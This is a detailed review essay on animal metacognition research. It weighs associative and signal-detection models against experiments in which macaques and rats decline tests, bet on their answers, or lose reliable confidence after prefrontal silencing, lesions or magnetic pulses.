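Researchers have argued sharply over these models. Le Pelley's 2014 commentary on another paper from Smith's group was titled "Primate polemic". Smith, Zakrzewski and Church say that journal editors and reviewers have recommended rejecting papers on animal metacognition because an associative model fitted the data. They also say that a distinguished colleague told them that seeing such fits had been a conversion experience.

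In response, they fit a rival model to Murph's choices. It uses the same noisy impressions, but replaces sensitivity and the pull of declining with the two lines of signal detection theory. In this model, Murph declines when an impression falls between the lines, because his confidence is low. The best fit put the lines at 27.1 and 34.2. This "metacognitive" model was off by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for the associative model.

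They do not claim that one model is better, because the two turn out to be the same. They simulated 17 animals with the two-line model, from one that never declined to one that declined over more than half the scale, and fitted the associative model to each. As the gap between the lines widened, the pull of declining rose along a single smooth curve that accounted for 99.93% of the variation.

In 2008, Smith's group simulated an animal judging time intervals at 71 levels, with decision lines at levels 23 and 49, and then tried to imitate it with response strengths. In the best imitation, the pull toward the response for each end of the scale faded with distance *d* from that end as exp(−0.098*d*), while the pull toward declining stayed at 0.110. These are equal when *d* is about 22.5 steps, which is level 23.5 counting from the bottom and level 48.5 counting from the top. The response strengths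 therefore indirectly draw almost the same two lines.

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church conclude that neither fit reveals anything about what goes on in the animal, because a different process could produce the same behavior. They contrast these models, which can fit two lines to almost any curve like Murph's, with a theory that the data could refute and did. That theory holds that animals remember a category as a collection of separate examples. It predicts that they will be less than fully willing to accept the category's most typical member, since no item can be close to all the examples at once. A macaque accepted the typical items far more readily than that, and the model's predictions were off by about ten percentage points per type of item.

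The argument is sound, and it limits both sides of the debate. Jozefowiez and colleagues had said that evidence for metacognition in animals would require a metacognitive model that fits better than its rivals, and that no such model existed. They said that inferring metacognition merely because existing models fail would be an argument from ignorance. If the two models are equivalent, a metacognitive model cannot pass their test on choice curves alone, and the critics cannot use those curves to show that metacognition is absent.

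Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a model without metacognition because it is simpler. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church reply that both models have two free parameters. They add that a single capacity for registering uncertainty would cover judgements of density, number, time and memory, whereas associative theorists keep proposing new cues as experimenters eliminate the old ones. They also think it odd to explain the same curve by metacognition in people and by conditioning in monkeys, given how much evolutionary history and brain structure the two share.

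Jozefowiez and colleagues accept the parallel but draw the opposite conclusion, that if reward learning can explain the monkeys' behavior, perhaps it also explains some of what people do. People's feelings of knowing seem to depend on how readily they retrieve cues related to the answer, as one would expect if ordinary associative learning produced them. I find neither argument from the parallel decisive.

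 What simplicity favours depends on what one counts, and here the two sides count different things.

Supporters of the response-strength model tend to overlook that it already uses information about the animal's own accuracy. The model needs *e*(*x*), a record of how often the animal has been wrong when a box looked a certain way, and the animal declines trials based on that record. The record is tied to the animal's inner impressions, since it has no access to the true levels. It could amount to "boxes that look like this bring time-outs", which is about boxes, or to "I tend to be wrong about boxes that look like this", which is about the animal's own judgement and would mean that the animal is monitoring its uncertainty. The stored number is the same in both cases, so no choice that depends only on that number can distinguish them.

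Modelling has established that an animal can show both standard signs of metacognition in a perceptual task with only a noisy impression of the stimulus and a history of payoffs. A perceptual experiment that finds only those signs is therefore weak evidence of it. Experiments have established that macaques need neither food for declining a trial nor immediate feedback on hard ones, and that one macaque's choices did not follow his errors. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain such behaviour in primates. That judgement is reasonable for the simplest accounts, in which an animal learns to avoid particular stimuli that have brought it time-outs. It is less secure against models that generalise or weigh payoffs, and the clearest result against explanations based on reward history comes from one of the two monkeys that Smith's team tested.

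### Extending the models to memory

Both kinds of model work best when the stimulus falls somewhere on a scale and the animal can still perceive it while deciding. Jozefowiez and colleagues also tried their model on memory tests, in which an animal sees a picture, waits and then has to identify it. They treated forgetting as noise that grows during the wait, making the animal's impression of the picture less reliable.

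The first simulation failed to match macaques, which decline memory tests more often after longer waits. The simulated animal declined more often at first, then less often. Longer waits added noise to its memory signals, pushing more of them past the two thresholds beyond which it answered instead of declining. It treated these strong signals as reliable, even when they were wrong, because it did not account for the length of the wait.

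The repaired model lets the simulated animal know how long it has waited and learn separate rewards for each delay. The animal then declines tests more often after longer waits and scores higher on those it takes. The repair relies on a public cue, the delay. If an experimenter keeps the delay constant while the strength of the memory varies, the simulated animal can use only its noisy impression of the picture.

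## Macaques that decline memory tests or bet on their answers

People and monkeys remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. J. David Smith, Wendy Shields and David Washburn used this pattern in 1998 in the first study of memory monitoring in macaques. Two monkeys saw four random shapes in a row and then a test shape. They could report whether the test shape had been in the list or decline the test. According to Hampton, both monkeys declined tests of the middle items more often than tests of the first and last ones. The shapes came at random from a set of 101, so a test shape itself gave no clue to its position in the list.

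Some of their other choices are harder to explain as monitoring. Both monkeys declined most often when the test shape had not been in the list. Abel found these trials hard, but Baker usually got them right when he answered. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to answer "no". If so, Baker may have learned to decline whenever he was slow, whatever his chance of being right.

### Response competition

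The test shape and the decline option also appeared together, which allows for response competition. A monkey can make only one response at a time, so anything that delays its answer gives it more time to choose the decline option instead.

Suppose a monkey's urge to touch the decline icon is equally likely to arise at any moment and takes three seconds to arise on average. When the monkey remembers the shape well, it answers after 0.6 seconds, and the urge arises before it answers on 18% of trials. When its memory is weak, it takes three seconds to answer, and the urge arises first on 63% of trials. The monkey therefore declines far more often when its memory is weak, even though the urge to decline does not depend on its memory.

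If this imaginary monkey had to accept or decline the test before it could answer, it would decline equally often whether or not it remembered.

### Deciding before the test appears

Hampton had macaques decide first in a 2001 paper, *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*. Each trial had the following steps.

1. The monkey studies a sample picture on a touchscreen.
2. The picture disappears and the monkey waits. During training Hampton had lengthened this delay until the monkey's accuracy was somewhere between guessing and perfect, so that it sometimes remembered the picture and sometimes forgot it.
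3. On two thirds of trials, two icons appear at the end of the delay. One leads to the memory test and the other declines it. On the remaining third, the forced trials, only the icon for taking the test appears.
4. If the monkey takes the test, it sees four pictures and has to touch the one it studied. A right answer earns a favourite food and a wrong one earns nothing. If it declines, it is certain to get a food it likes less.

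The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they were forced to take. Hampton tested only two monkeys. One met his criteria for detecting the absence of a memory in every condition, and the other met them in all but one.

The monkey chooses whether to take the test before the four test pictures appear, so it can't base its choice on how alike they look or on its own hesitation in answering. For the same reason, Smith's signal detection account of declining, in which the monkey compares a test picture with its memory, can't apply at this point.

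The monkeys could still have used events earlier in the trial as cues to decline. A noise in the corridor or a bout of grooming, for example, might make a monkey forget the sample and also become its cue to decline. Hampton checked this with occasional trials that had the usual delay but no sample. Noises and grooming should be no more common on these trials, so a monkey relying on them would have declined at its usual rate. Instead, the monkeys declined the great majority of these trials.

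They also declined more often after longer delays, but a monkey could do that by judging how much time had passed. The difference between chosen and forced trials is better evidence because it appeared when the delay was constant. Hampton also used new pictures every day, which rules out habits tied to particular pictures.

Hampton concedes one exception. A monkey might be attentive on some trials and inattentive on others, recognise which from its posture or general arousal, and learn to decline the test when it had been inattentive. This would explain the trials without a sample only if the sample itself makes the monkey attentive. That is somewhat plausible, since a picture that may lead to food is likely to catch a monkey's attention.

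Even if the monkeys did consult their memories, they may not have done so in much detail. Hampton describes three possibilities. The monkey might detect only that it has a memory, without knowing what the memory is of. It might call up the picture and judge how vivid it is. Or it might try to recall the episode of studying the picture, and decline the test if it can't.

### Raisins under cups

Trials with no sample are also unusual, and a monkey might decline them for that reason alone. In *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2009), Templer tested this possibility with six macaques and real food. Templer and Hampton published the work in 2012.

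The monkey watched an experimenter hide two raisins under one of four identical cups. A barrier then hid the cups for a delay, which Templer set for each monkey so that the monkey would find the raisins on roughly 40% to 70% of trials. The monkey could then lift one cup, or slide a panel aside and take the single raisin that was always behind it. If the monkey has probability *p* of choosing the right cup, lifting a cup yields more raisins on average than the panel only when *p* is above one half. If the monkey has forgotten where the raisins are, *p* is one quarter.

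The monkeys found the raisins on 80% of the trials they chose to take and 61% of those they were forced to take. But they did better when the raisins were under one of the two nearer cups, and they declined more often when the raisins were under one of the two farther cups. When Templer analyzed near and far cups separately, the advantage for chosen trials was no longer statistically reliable. The monkeys could have produced the overall result by declining whenever the food was far away.

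Templer then ran three more experiments in which the position of the cup could not explain the result. In the first, the experimenter sometimes hid nothing. The monkeys declined 96% of these trials and 31% of normal ones, and the difference was clear in the first session, before they had much chance to learn how such trials turned out. In the second, Templer mixed delays of 3 seconds and 96 seconds with the usual ones. On forced trials the monkeys found the raisins 92% of the time after 3 seconds and 29% after 96, barely better than guessing. They declined fewer than 1% of tests after the short delay and 91% after the long one.

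The third experiment tested whether the monkeys declined tests simply because a trial was unusual. On some trials the experimenter lifted the cup a second time to show the raisins again. This was as unusual as hiding nothing, but it should have strengthened the memory. A monkey that declined odd trials would therefore decline more often after a second showing, while a monkey that monitored its memory would decline less often. On average, the monkeys declined 33% of tests after two showings and 56% after one.

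| Monkey | Declined when nothing was hidden | Declined after one showing | Declined after two showings | Tests taken after 96 seconds, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 97% | 64% | 40% | 10 |
| M2 | 83% | 58% | 23% | 1 |
| M3 | 100% | 44% | 38% | 8 |
| M4 | 97% | 53% | 8% | 8 |
| M5 | 97% | 50% | 48% | 9 |
| M6 | 100% | 66% | 40% | 9 |

All six monkeys declined nearly every test when there was nothing to remember, but their responses to the second showing varied widely, and it made almost no difference to M5. After 96 seconds, two monkeys were reliably more accurate on tests they chose to take than on forced ones, but the result for one of them, M2, rests on the only test it chose to take at that delay in twenty sessions.

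These experiments make it unlikely that monkeys decline a test just because it is strange. They are weaker evidence of monitoring than Hampton's, because the cups and the panel were within reach at the same time. Response competition predicts all three results. A monkey that saw no food hidden, or saw it long ago, is not strongly drawn to any cup, so it takes the panel. A second showing draws it more strongly to the right cup.

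### Remembering which came first

In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) tested six macaques on the order in which they had seen pictures, to find out whether monkeys can monitor how well they remember a relation between two events or can register only whether a memory is there.

Each monkey saw five pictures in a row, drawn at random from a set of 6,000, and touched each one. Half a second after the last picture, two of the five appeared side by side, and the monkey had to touch the one that had appeared first in the sequence. A right answer earned two pellets, a wrong one led to a ten-second time-out, and declining the test earned one pellet.

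This test is harder when the two pictures were close together in the list, and a monkey cannot tell from the pictures themselves how far apart they were. The monkeys made more errors on close pairs and declined them more often. They were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

The relevant evidence is that the monkeys declined some pairs more often than others. Their overall rate of declining is weak evidence, because the researchers partly set it. A monkey that guesses between two pictures earns one pellet on average, the same as for declining, so declining is better than guessing only because it avoids the time-out. If a monkey declined too rarely or too often in training, the researchers changed the number of touches it had to make to collect the pellet for declining, aiming for a rate between 30% and 70%.

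Templer and colleagues checked three other explanations.

The first possible explanation was that the monkeys declined when they were slow. They took an average of 1.57 seconds to choose the decline icon and 1.37 seconds to choose the test icon. But they were no slower on close pairs than on distant ones, so slowness can't explain why they declined close pairs more often. This check covers only the time they took to touch an icon, so a monkey might still have looked back and forth between the two pictures more often on close pairs and used that as its cue.

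The second was response competition. The monkey could see the two pictures while deciding, but they did not respond to touch until it had accepted the test, so it could not answer before it had a chance to decline. This is a weaker safeguard than Hampton's, in which the monkey decides before seeing the test, because a strong attraction to one picture could still make a monkey quick to accept.

The third possibility was that the monkeys were monitoring the strength of single memories, which fade with time, rather than their memory for order. If so, they should have treated pairs from the start of the list differently from equally spaced pairs near the end. None of the three comparisons showed a reliable difference, although one came close (*p* = 0.051). With only six monkeys, the study could have missed a modest effect.

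### Seven explanations for looking again

Benjamin Basile, Hampton and colleagues compared memory monitoring with six rival explanations of why macaques look into the tubes when they have not seen where the food went. Their 2015 paper, *Evaluation of Seven Hypotheses for Metamemory Performance in Rhesus Monkeys*, used a computer version of the problem in which a monkey could take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. The rival explanations lead to different predictions.

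1. Behavioural cues. The monkey has learned to look again after it wavers or responds slowly. It should choose badly if it has to decide before the test has given it anything to waver over.
2. Rote learning. The monkey has memorised what to do on each type of trial, such as looking when a barrier blocked its view. Among trials of the same type, it should not look again more often on those where its memory happens to be poor.
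3. Violated expectations. A trial without the usual hiding of food surprises the monkey, and a surprised animal looks around. It should look again on odd trials, but not on ordinary trials where it has forgotten.
4. Response competition. The pattern should disappear if no answer is available when the monkey chooses.
5. A general search strategy. Monkeys search by habit for food they cannot see. That habit gives a monkey no reason to ask a computer to show it a picture again.
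6. Posture. The monkey keeps its body turned towards the right place throughout the delay, as animals did in Walter Hunter's early experiments on memory, and looks only if it has lost that position. This can't help if the answer might appear anywhere on the screen.

Basile and colleagues found no evidence for any of these six. The monkeys repeatedly behaved as memory monitoring predicts, asking to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether the experimenters had weakened it or it had varied naturally. The natural variation is stronger evidence because the experimenters had done nothing on those trials that the monkeys could have noticed. There was also limited evidence that the monkeys were sensitive to how easily a memory came to them.

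Basile and colleagues concluded that macaques can use the strength of a memory, a private cue, to decide when to seek information.

### Betting after the answer

Kornell and colleagues removed response competition by having monkeys bet after they answered. The monkeys first learned to bet on perceptual judgements, such as which of several lines was longest. In the later memory task, a monkey saw six pictures one at a time, then nine together, and had to touch the one it had seen before betting on its answer.

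A monkey guessing among nine pictures is right one time in nine, so a high bet of three tokens on a guess loses 2.33 tokens on average. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones, without having to relearn how to bet in the new task. They can't have been relying on how particular lines looked, because the memory task had no lines.

But the monkeys also took longer when they answered wrong, and they bet low more often after slow answers. Hampton points out that the transfer to a new task does not rule out response time as their cue. Slow answers tend to be wrong in both perceptual and memory tasks, so a monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer could apply the same rule in the new task.

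*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* describes experiments that investigate what betting requires by giving people the same kind of task. Autistic children and adolescents judged their own accuracy less well than others did when they rated their confidence explicitly, but not when they placed bets. Adults' explicit ratings, but not their bets, were less accurate when they also had to do a second task that involved thinking about other people's minds. These results suggest that people can bet sensibly without the kind of thinking they use to describe their confidence. Their bets could still have involved monitoring, in the form of procedural metacognition.

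In experiments published in 2014, Gin Morgan, Kornell and colleagues had macaques bet both before and after a memory test. Both kinds of bet reflected the monkeys' accuracy. A monkey that bets before the test cannot use the speed of its answer, so answer speed alone does not explain those bets. The monkeys may still have used different information for the two kinds of bet. *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* also suggests that macaques use different information for judgements before and after a decision.

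### From perception to memory

A monkey with a general signal of uncertainty should be able to use it in very different tasks. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown (2015) trained 12 macaques to find a target among three identical distractors, such as a square of one size among squares of another. Brown then let them decline trials for a small, guaranteed reward, and gave them three similar tasks in which the target differed in brightness, arc length or rotation. Next, the monkeys took a memory test with the decline option on the same screen. In a final memory test, they had to choose whether to take the test before it appeared.

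The monkeys' choices varied with difficulty even in this last test. A rule such as "decline when the pictures look alike" could work in all four perceptual tasks, but not for a memory test that has not yet appeared. Brown calls the evidence for a general private cue provisional. Six of the monkeys had already taken part in Templer's experiments with cups, so they were not learning to decline memory tests for the first time. In a 2019 summary of this and similar studies, Hampton says that monkeys' metacognitive skill carries over to new domains "at least weakly".

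Hampton also reports that monkeys improve their accuracy more when they can see the test while deciding whether to take it than when they must decide beforehand. Response competition may account for some of the difference, because the possible answers are present and can compete for the monkey's response. But seeing the test also gives the monkey more information, such as how similar the options look and whether one of them seems familiar. Before the test, it may have little more to go on than the presence or absence of a memory.

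## Macaques whose confidence comes apart from their accuracy

When a macaque bets well on its own answers, its confidence may come directly from the judgement that produced the answer, or from a separate process that assesses that judgement. Researchers can rarely tell which from a healthy monkey's behaviour, because its answers and bets tend to be good or bad together, so they have tried to disturb one without affecting the other. If both depend on a single signal, degrading that signal should make both worse. If the bets depend on a further process, disrupting that process should make only the bets worse.

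### Measuring how well bets follow answers

The simulated animal that judged boxes from a noisy impression *x* now also bets. Every box now has a true value of −1 (sparse) or 1 (dense), the noise still has a standard deviation of 1, and the animal bets high when *x* is more than 1 from the boundary at 0. The table compares this animal with one whose impressions are twice as noisy and one that bets at random.

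| | Right answers | Right after a high bet | Right after a low bet | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84% | 96% | 72% | 0.33 |
| Twice the noise | 69% | 76% | 56% | 0.20 |
| Random bets | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0 |

The last column is the phi coefficient, which measures how well bets follow accuracy:

φ = (*CH* × *IL* − *CL* × *IH*) / √(*C* × *I* × *H* × *L*)

*CH* is the number of correct answers with a high bet, *IL* the number of incorrect answers with a low bet, and so on. *C*, *I*, *H* and *L* are the totals of correct answers, incorrect answers, high bets and low bets. A monkey that bet high after every correct answer and low after every incorrect one would score 1.

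Phi falls when the primary task gets harder, as the second row shows, and it also changes if a monkey becomes bolder, so researchers often use a second measure, the ratio *meta-d′*/*d′*. In signal detection theory, *d′* is the distance between the two kinds of stimulus in units of noise, which is 2 in the first row and 1 in the second. *Meta-d′* is the *d′* that would produce the observed bets if the animal bet directly on *x*. The ratio is 1 in the first two rows and 0 in the third. Researchers look for a drop in this ratio with no change in *d′* to test whether something beyond the primary judgement produces confidence.

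### Neurons that carry the choice and the confidence together

In 2009 Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen recorded from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. Their monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and on some trials they could take a smaller, certain reward instead. The neurons fired strongly before a monkey chose one direction and weakly before it chose the other. When the monkey took the certain reward, the neurons tended to fire at a rate in between.

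These neurons carry information about confidence, but they could do so without monitoring anything. If their firing rate behaves like *x* in the simulation, it is only an estimate of how the dots are moving. Which side of the boundary it falls on gives the choice, and its distance from the boundary gives the confidence. Damage to such neurons should therefore impair both choices and confidence.

Paul Middlebrooks and Marc Sommer trained two monkeys to make a visual decision, report it with an eye movement and then bet on it. According to their 2011 paper, *Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task*, the monkeys learned within a few weeks to base their bets on their decisions, and neither visual cues nor reaction times explained the bets. In 2012 they published recordings from three frontal areas of monkeys doing this kind of task. Activity in all three areas was correlated with decisions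 and with bets, but they found activity that linked a decision to the appropriate bet only in the supplementary eye field.

That is closer to what a monitoring process would need. But recordings cannot show whether the monkey used the activity to bet or could have decided just as well without it.

### Silencing parts of the frontal cortex

In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017) tested this by switching off small patches of the frontal cortex in two Japanese macaques. Each trial had these steps:

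1. The monkey saw four pictures, one after another.
2. After a few seconds it saw a test picture beside a symbol meaning "not seen". It moved a joystick towards the picture if it had been in the list and towards the symbol if it had not. It received no feedback.
3. Four seconds later the betting stage began. A high bet earned the largest drink after a right answer, and nothing but a ten-second time-out after a wrong one. A low bet always earned a smaller drink.

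The monkeys bet high more often when they had been right. They answered more slowly when they were wrong, but their bets did not follow their speed, so they were not using speed as a cue, a possibility that makes earlier betting experiments harder to interpret.

Miyamoto and colleagues scanned the monkeys' brains and compared activity at the moment of answering on high-bet and low-bet trials. For the first three pictures in the list, activity was higher on high-bet trials in a patch of the dorsal prefrontal cortex around area 9. For the last picture, the difference appeared further back, in area 6, at the front of the supplementary eye field. The team then injected each patch, on both sides of the brain, with muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neurons.

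With area 9 silenced, the monkeys' bets on the first three pictures matched their accuracy less well (*p* = 0.0014 over nine sessions), while their bets on the last picture showed no reliable change. With area 6 silenced, the match was reliably worse only for the last picture (*p* = 0.046). Based on the test statistics, the average drop in phi was about 2.1 times its session-to-session standard deviation in the first case and 1.2 times in the second. By the same calculation, memory itself changed by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Injections of salt water had no effect on the bets.

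The strongest part of this result is that the drug impaired the monkeys' bets on only some of the pictures. If it had made them careless or thirsty, or had made them forget which symbol meant a high bet, it should have impaired their bets on all the pictures. The monkeys' expectation of a drink is also unlikely to explain the result, since a high bet could earn the same drink whichever picture the monkey had recognised.

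The evidence that memory stayed intact is a little weaker. Monkeys usually did about 60 trials after an injection, and half of these tested a picture from the list. If the four positions came up equally often, only seven or eight trials per session tested the last picture, so a small loss of memory for it could have gone undetected.

The two patches did not account for the monkeys' confidence that they had *not* seen a picture. In the 2017 scans, area 10, at the very front of the brain, showed activity related to bets on new pictures, but it was not significant after statistical correction. Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues (2018) silenced this area in *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience*. The monkeys could still tell new pictures from old ones and still bet well on the old ones, but their bets on new pictures got worse.

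The University of Tokyo's announcement, *Neural origins of 'awareness of ignorance'* (2018), describes this as a source of "self-awareness of one's own ignorance" and cites Socrates. The experiment supports a narrower claim, which differs from Socrates' point. The monkeys were usually right that they had not seen a new picture, but they lost the ability to bet well on a correct judgement.

Similarly, Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan concluded in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (2012) that damage to the prefrontal cortex makes people's judgements of their own performance less accurate while leaving the performance relatively intact.

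### Monkeys with permanent lesions

Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, studied 13 macaques. Three had lost the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the outer part of area 9. Three had lost part of the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and seven had no lesion. The monkeys saw a red cross and, after a delay, had to pick its position from two options. The delay varied in one version of the task, and the distance between the two positions varied in the other.

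Because these monkeys had no way to bet, Kwok and colleagues treated each monkey's faster half of answers as confident and its slower half as doubtful. In the version with varying distances, speed was less closely related to accuracy in the monkeys with dorsolateral lesions than in the healthy ones. The groups differed in *meta-d′*/*d′* (*p* = 0.028), and group membership accounted for 55% of the variation between monkeys. This difference did not appear in the version with varying delays, and the orbitofrontal lesions had no detectable effect in either version.

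Kwok and colleagues conclude that the lesions spared memory and damaged introspection. There are several reasons for doubt.

The difference in accuracy between the groups in the crucial version was also close to significant (*p* = 0.061). The formula that gives 55% for *meta-d′*/*d′* gives 46% for accuracy. With three monkeys in each lesion group, this result is poor evidence that the groups were equally accurate.

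The healthy monkeys were not very good at the crucial version either. Kwok and colleagues randomly shuffled each monkey's fast and slow answers to find the scores expected by chance. Only two of the six healthy monkeys that completed this version scored higher than 95% of the shuffled results.

Speed is also a questionable measure of confidence. A strong memory can make an answer both quick and right without the monkey assessing anything, as in response competition. A lesion that weakens the link between speed and accuracy may therefore have changed what makes a monkey quick. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that speed is a rough proxy, but point out that monkeys don't have to be trained to use it, as they do with bets. However, the monkey gains nothing by answering quickly only when it is right, so this experiment lacks the second action that makes a decline test or a bet informative.

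### A magnetic pulse during the judgement

In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022), two macaques, Neptune and Uranus, saw two pictures that differed in sharpness. One monkey had to touch the sharper picture and the other the blurrier one. To get water for a correct choice, the monkey then had to keep its hand on the picture for an unpredictable time, between about 5 and 11 seconds. It could let go at any moment and start a new trial, so how long it was willing to wait showed how confident it was. Researchers had earlier used such waiting tests with rats.

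On some days, the team used a magnetic coil to deliver a single pulse to area 46d, in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. On other days, they turned the coil 90 degrees, which kept the click and vibration without stimulating the brain. The pulse came a tenth of a second after either the pictures appeared or the monkey chose.

With the coil turned away, each extra second of waiting multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 1.16 for Neptune and 1.19 for Uranus. When a real pulse came just after the pictures appeared, the multiplier was 1.00 for both monkeys, so waiting time no longer predicted accuracy. The pulse did not change how long the monkeys waited on average, and they were right about as often. A pulse after the choice made no difference.

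The monkeys' similar accuracy with and without a real pulse is limited evidence that the pulse did not harm their perception, because the computer adjusted the difference in sharpness throughout the session to keep accuracy steady. If the pulse had harmed their vision, the computer would have made the pictures easier and their scores would not have fallen. Cai and colleagues compared the difficulty with and without a real pulse. It was about the same for Neptune (*p* = 0.80), but the difference was closer to significance for Uranus (*p* = 0.074). The pulse also did not reliably change how accuracy rose with the difference in sharpness. The evidence that perception was unharmed is therefore good for Neptune and somewhat weaker for Uranus.

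The pulse also seems to have changed what the monkeys based their confidence on. Normally their waiting time was unrelated to how quickly they had answered. After a pulse during the judgement, they waited a little longer when they had answered quickly (a correlation of −0.20 between answering time and waiting time). Cai and colleagues suggest that, without their usual source of confidence, the monkeys relied on how fast they had answered, which is a public cue.

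Cai and colleagues also tested whether the same monkeys were equally good at judging their perception and their memory. Over 20 days of each task, a monkey's accuracy in one was weakly correlated with its accuracy in the other, but its *meta-d′*/*d′* scores were not reliably correlated. They conclude that confidence is largely specific to each domain. This fits the separate brain patches that Miyamoto and colleagues found for different kinds of memory, but it fits less well with Brown's finding that monkeys transfer the skill of declining trials from perceptual tasks to memory tests. Both findings could hold if different parts of the brain produce doubt about perception and memory, but a monkey can apply what it learns about using one kind of doubt to the other. The evidence for separate domains is also modest, because a daily score based on about 120 trials is noisy, and noise weakens correlations.

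### What the separate process might be doing

The silencing experiments make it very likely that macaques' bets depend on something that their answers do not. If a single signal supplied both, silencing could not have disrupted the bets while leaving the answers as accurate as before. Choice curves cannot establish this, because in both the reward-learning models and the two-line model of signal detection theory, answers and declines are based on the same impression.

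The extra process may not represent the monkey's own state. Area 9 might work out how much the high bet is worth. Its output would then be about the pink symbol that means "high bet" to one of the monkeys, not about the monkey's memory. The calculation would need a signal from memory, but so does any choice based on something the monkey remembers. Alternatively, area 9 might simply keep the strength of the memory available during the four seconds between the answer and the bet.

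A third possibility is that area 46d gathered its own evidence about the pictures while other areas made the choice. The timing of the magnetic pulse suggests this, because only the early pulse did harm. If the area had inspected the judgement once it was finished, a pulse after the choice should have been more harmful. Separate evidence could let a monkey judge how likely its choice was to be right without monitoring the process that produced the choice. Disrupting that evidence would then make its confidence less reliable but leave its choices as accurate as before.

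Subias and colleagues interpret the results from monkeys with disturbed prefrontal cortex as support for procedural metacognition. The monkeys knew the answer but behaved as if they did not, so knowing something is separable from acting on that knowledge. The term fits if it means only that a confidence signal guides behaviour, but using it doesn't settle whether the signal is about the monkey's own state or about the pictures.

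In a 2013 experiment by Smith's group, a memory load made healthy macaques decline less often without disrupting their other answers. This agrees with the silencing results, since the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is important for working memory. But a monkey that declines less often may still be monitoring its uncertainty. It may have become more willing to risk an error, or too busy to consider declining. In the model with a noisy impression *x*, a busy monkey might decline only when *x* is within 0.1 of the boundary instead of within 0.385. It would decline far fewer trials, but they would still be the ones on which it was most likely to be wrong. To show that the load disrupts monitoring itself, an experiment would need to find that the remaining declines are misplaced, as the bets of Miyamoto's monkeys were.

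The other experiment changed monkeys' confidence by changing the contrast of pictures. In 2017 Stephen Ferrigno, Nate Kornell and Jessica Cantlon had macaques look at a picture, pick it out from several, and bet on their answer. The monkeys bet high more often on high-contrast pictures, although they were no more accurate on them. People are prone to a similar illusion. In 2008 Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel found that people expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size made little difference to what they remembered.

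The contrast of the pictures, which any observer can see, affected the monkeys' bets but not their answers, so the bets must have drawn on more than the strength of their memories. Rewards within the experiment do not easily explain the preference for betting high on clear pictures, because doing so brought no more reward than betting high on faint ones. The monkeys may have learned the habit in earlier tasks in which clear pictures were easier.

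The monkeys may instead have relied on how easily they saw the picture, as people seem to do with large print. That ease depends on the viewer as well as the picture, so a monkey that used it would be tracking something about its own processing, though it might mistake it for a feature of the picture. High contrast makes a picture both clearer and easier to see, so the illusion alone can't show which of the two the monkeys used. An experimenter could try to separate them by making a picture easier to see without changing how it looks, for example by showing it very briefly beforehand.

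## Rats and mice that decline, wait or ask for a hint

Humans and macaques last shared an ancestor about 25 million years ago, and both last shared one with rats about 80 million years ago. Templer (2019), in *Slow Progress with the Most Widely Used Animal Model*, gives these dates to explain why rats are worth testing. If rats can monitor their own memories, the ability may be much older than the experiments on monkeys suggest.

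### Sorting noises into short and long

Foote and Crystal (2007) published the first report of metacognition in rats, *Metacognition in the Rat*. They adapted Hampton's procedure, in which macaques chose whether to take a memory test before they saw it.

A rat heard a burst of noise that was either short (2.00, 2.44, 2.97 or 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42, 5.38, 6.56 or 8.00 seconds). On two thirds of trials, two holes in the wall then lit up. If the rat poked its nose into one, two levers came out, one for "short" and one for "long". If it poked its nose into the other, it declined the test. On the remaining third of trials, only the first hole lit up, so the rat had to take the test. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer none, and declining three.

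The rats showed both standard signs. They declined the test more often when the noise lasted close to four seconds, and on those noises they were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had no choice. Foote and Crystal concluded that rats know when they do not know the answer. The levers came out only after the rat had chosen a hole, so response competition and hesitation over the levers cannot explain the choice.

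Only three of the eight trained rats produced these results. The other five took the test about 98% of the time. Foote and Crystal thought that these five had not learned what the holes did, so they did not count them as evidence for or against metacognition.

### Three pellets for certain

The payoffs may also explain why five rats hardly ever declined. A guess earns 0.5 × 6 = 3 pellets on average, the same as declining. A rat that cares only about the number of pellets therefore never gains by declining, however unsure it is, as the model of Jozefowiez and colleagues implies.

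Putanumonit's blog post *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022) makes this point about the experiment and suggests that the five rats had simply learned to earn the most food. They may have been monitoring their uncertainty, but the experiment gave them no reason to show it. A reward of four pellets for declining would have given them a reason, because declining would then have earned more on average than answering whenever a rat's chance of being right was below two thirds.

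The three rats that did decline must have had some other reason. Jozefowiez and colleagues attributed their choice to a dislike of risk, but Foote and Crystal cited evidence that rats in similar situations tend to prefer the gamble.

Dislike of risk also cannot easily explain how often the rats declined easy tests. By Putanumonit's approximate figures, the three rats declined 0%, 40% and 20% of the easiest tests and 15%, 70% and 45% of the hardest. The second rat was right on more than 95% of the easiest tests when it could not decline. Even if all its errors fell among the 40% of tests it would have declined, it would have been right on at least 87% of those. Taking those tests would have earned it more than five pellets each on average, while declining earned it three.

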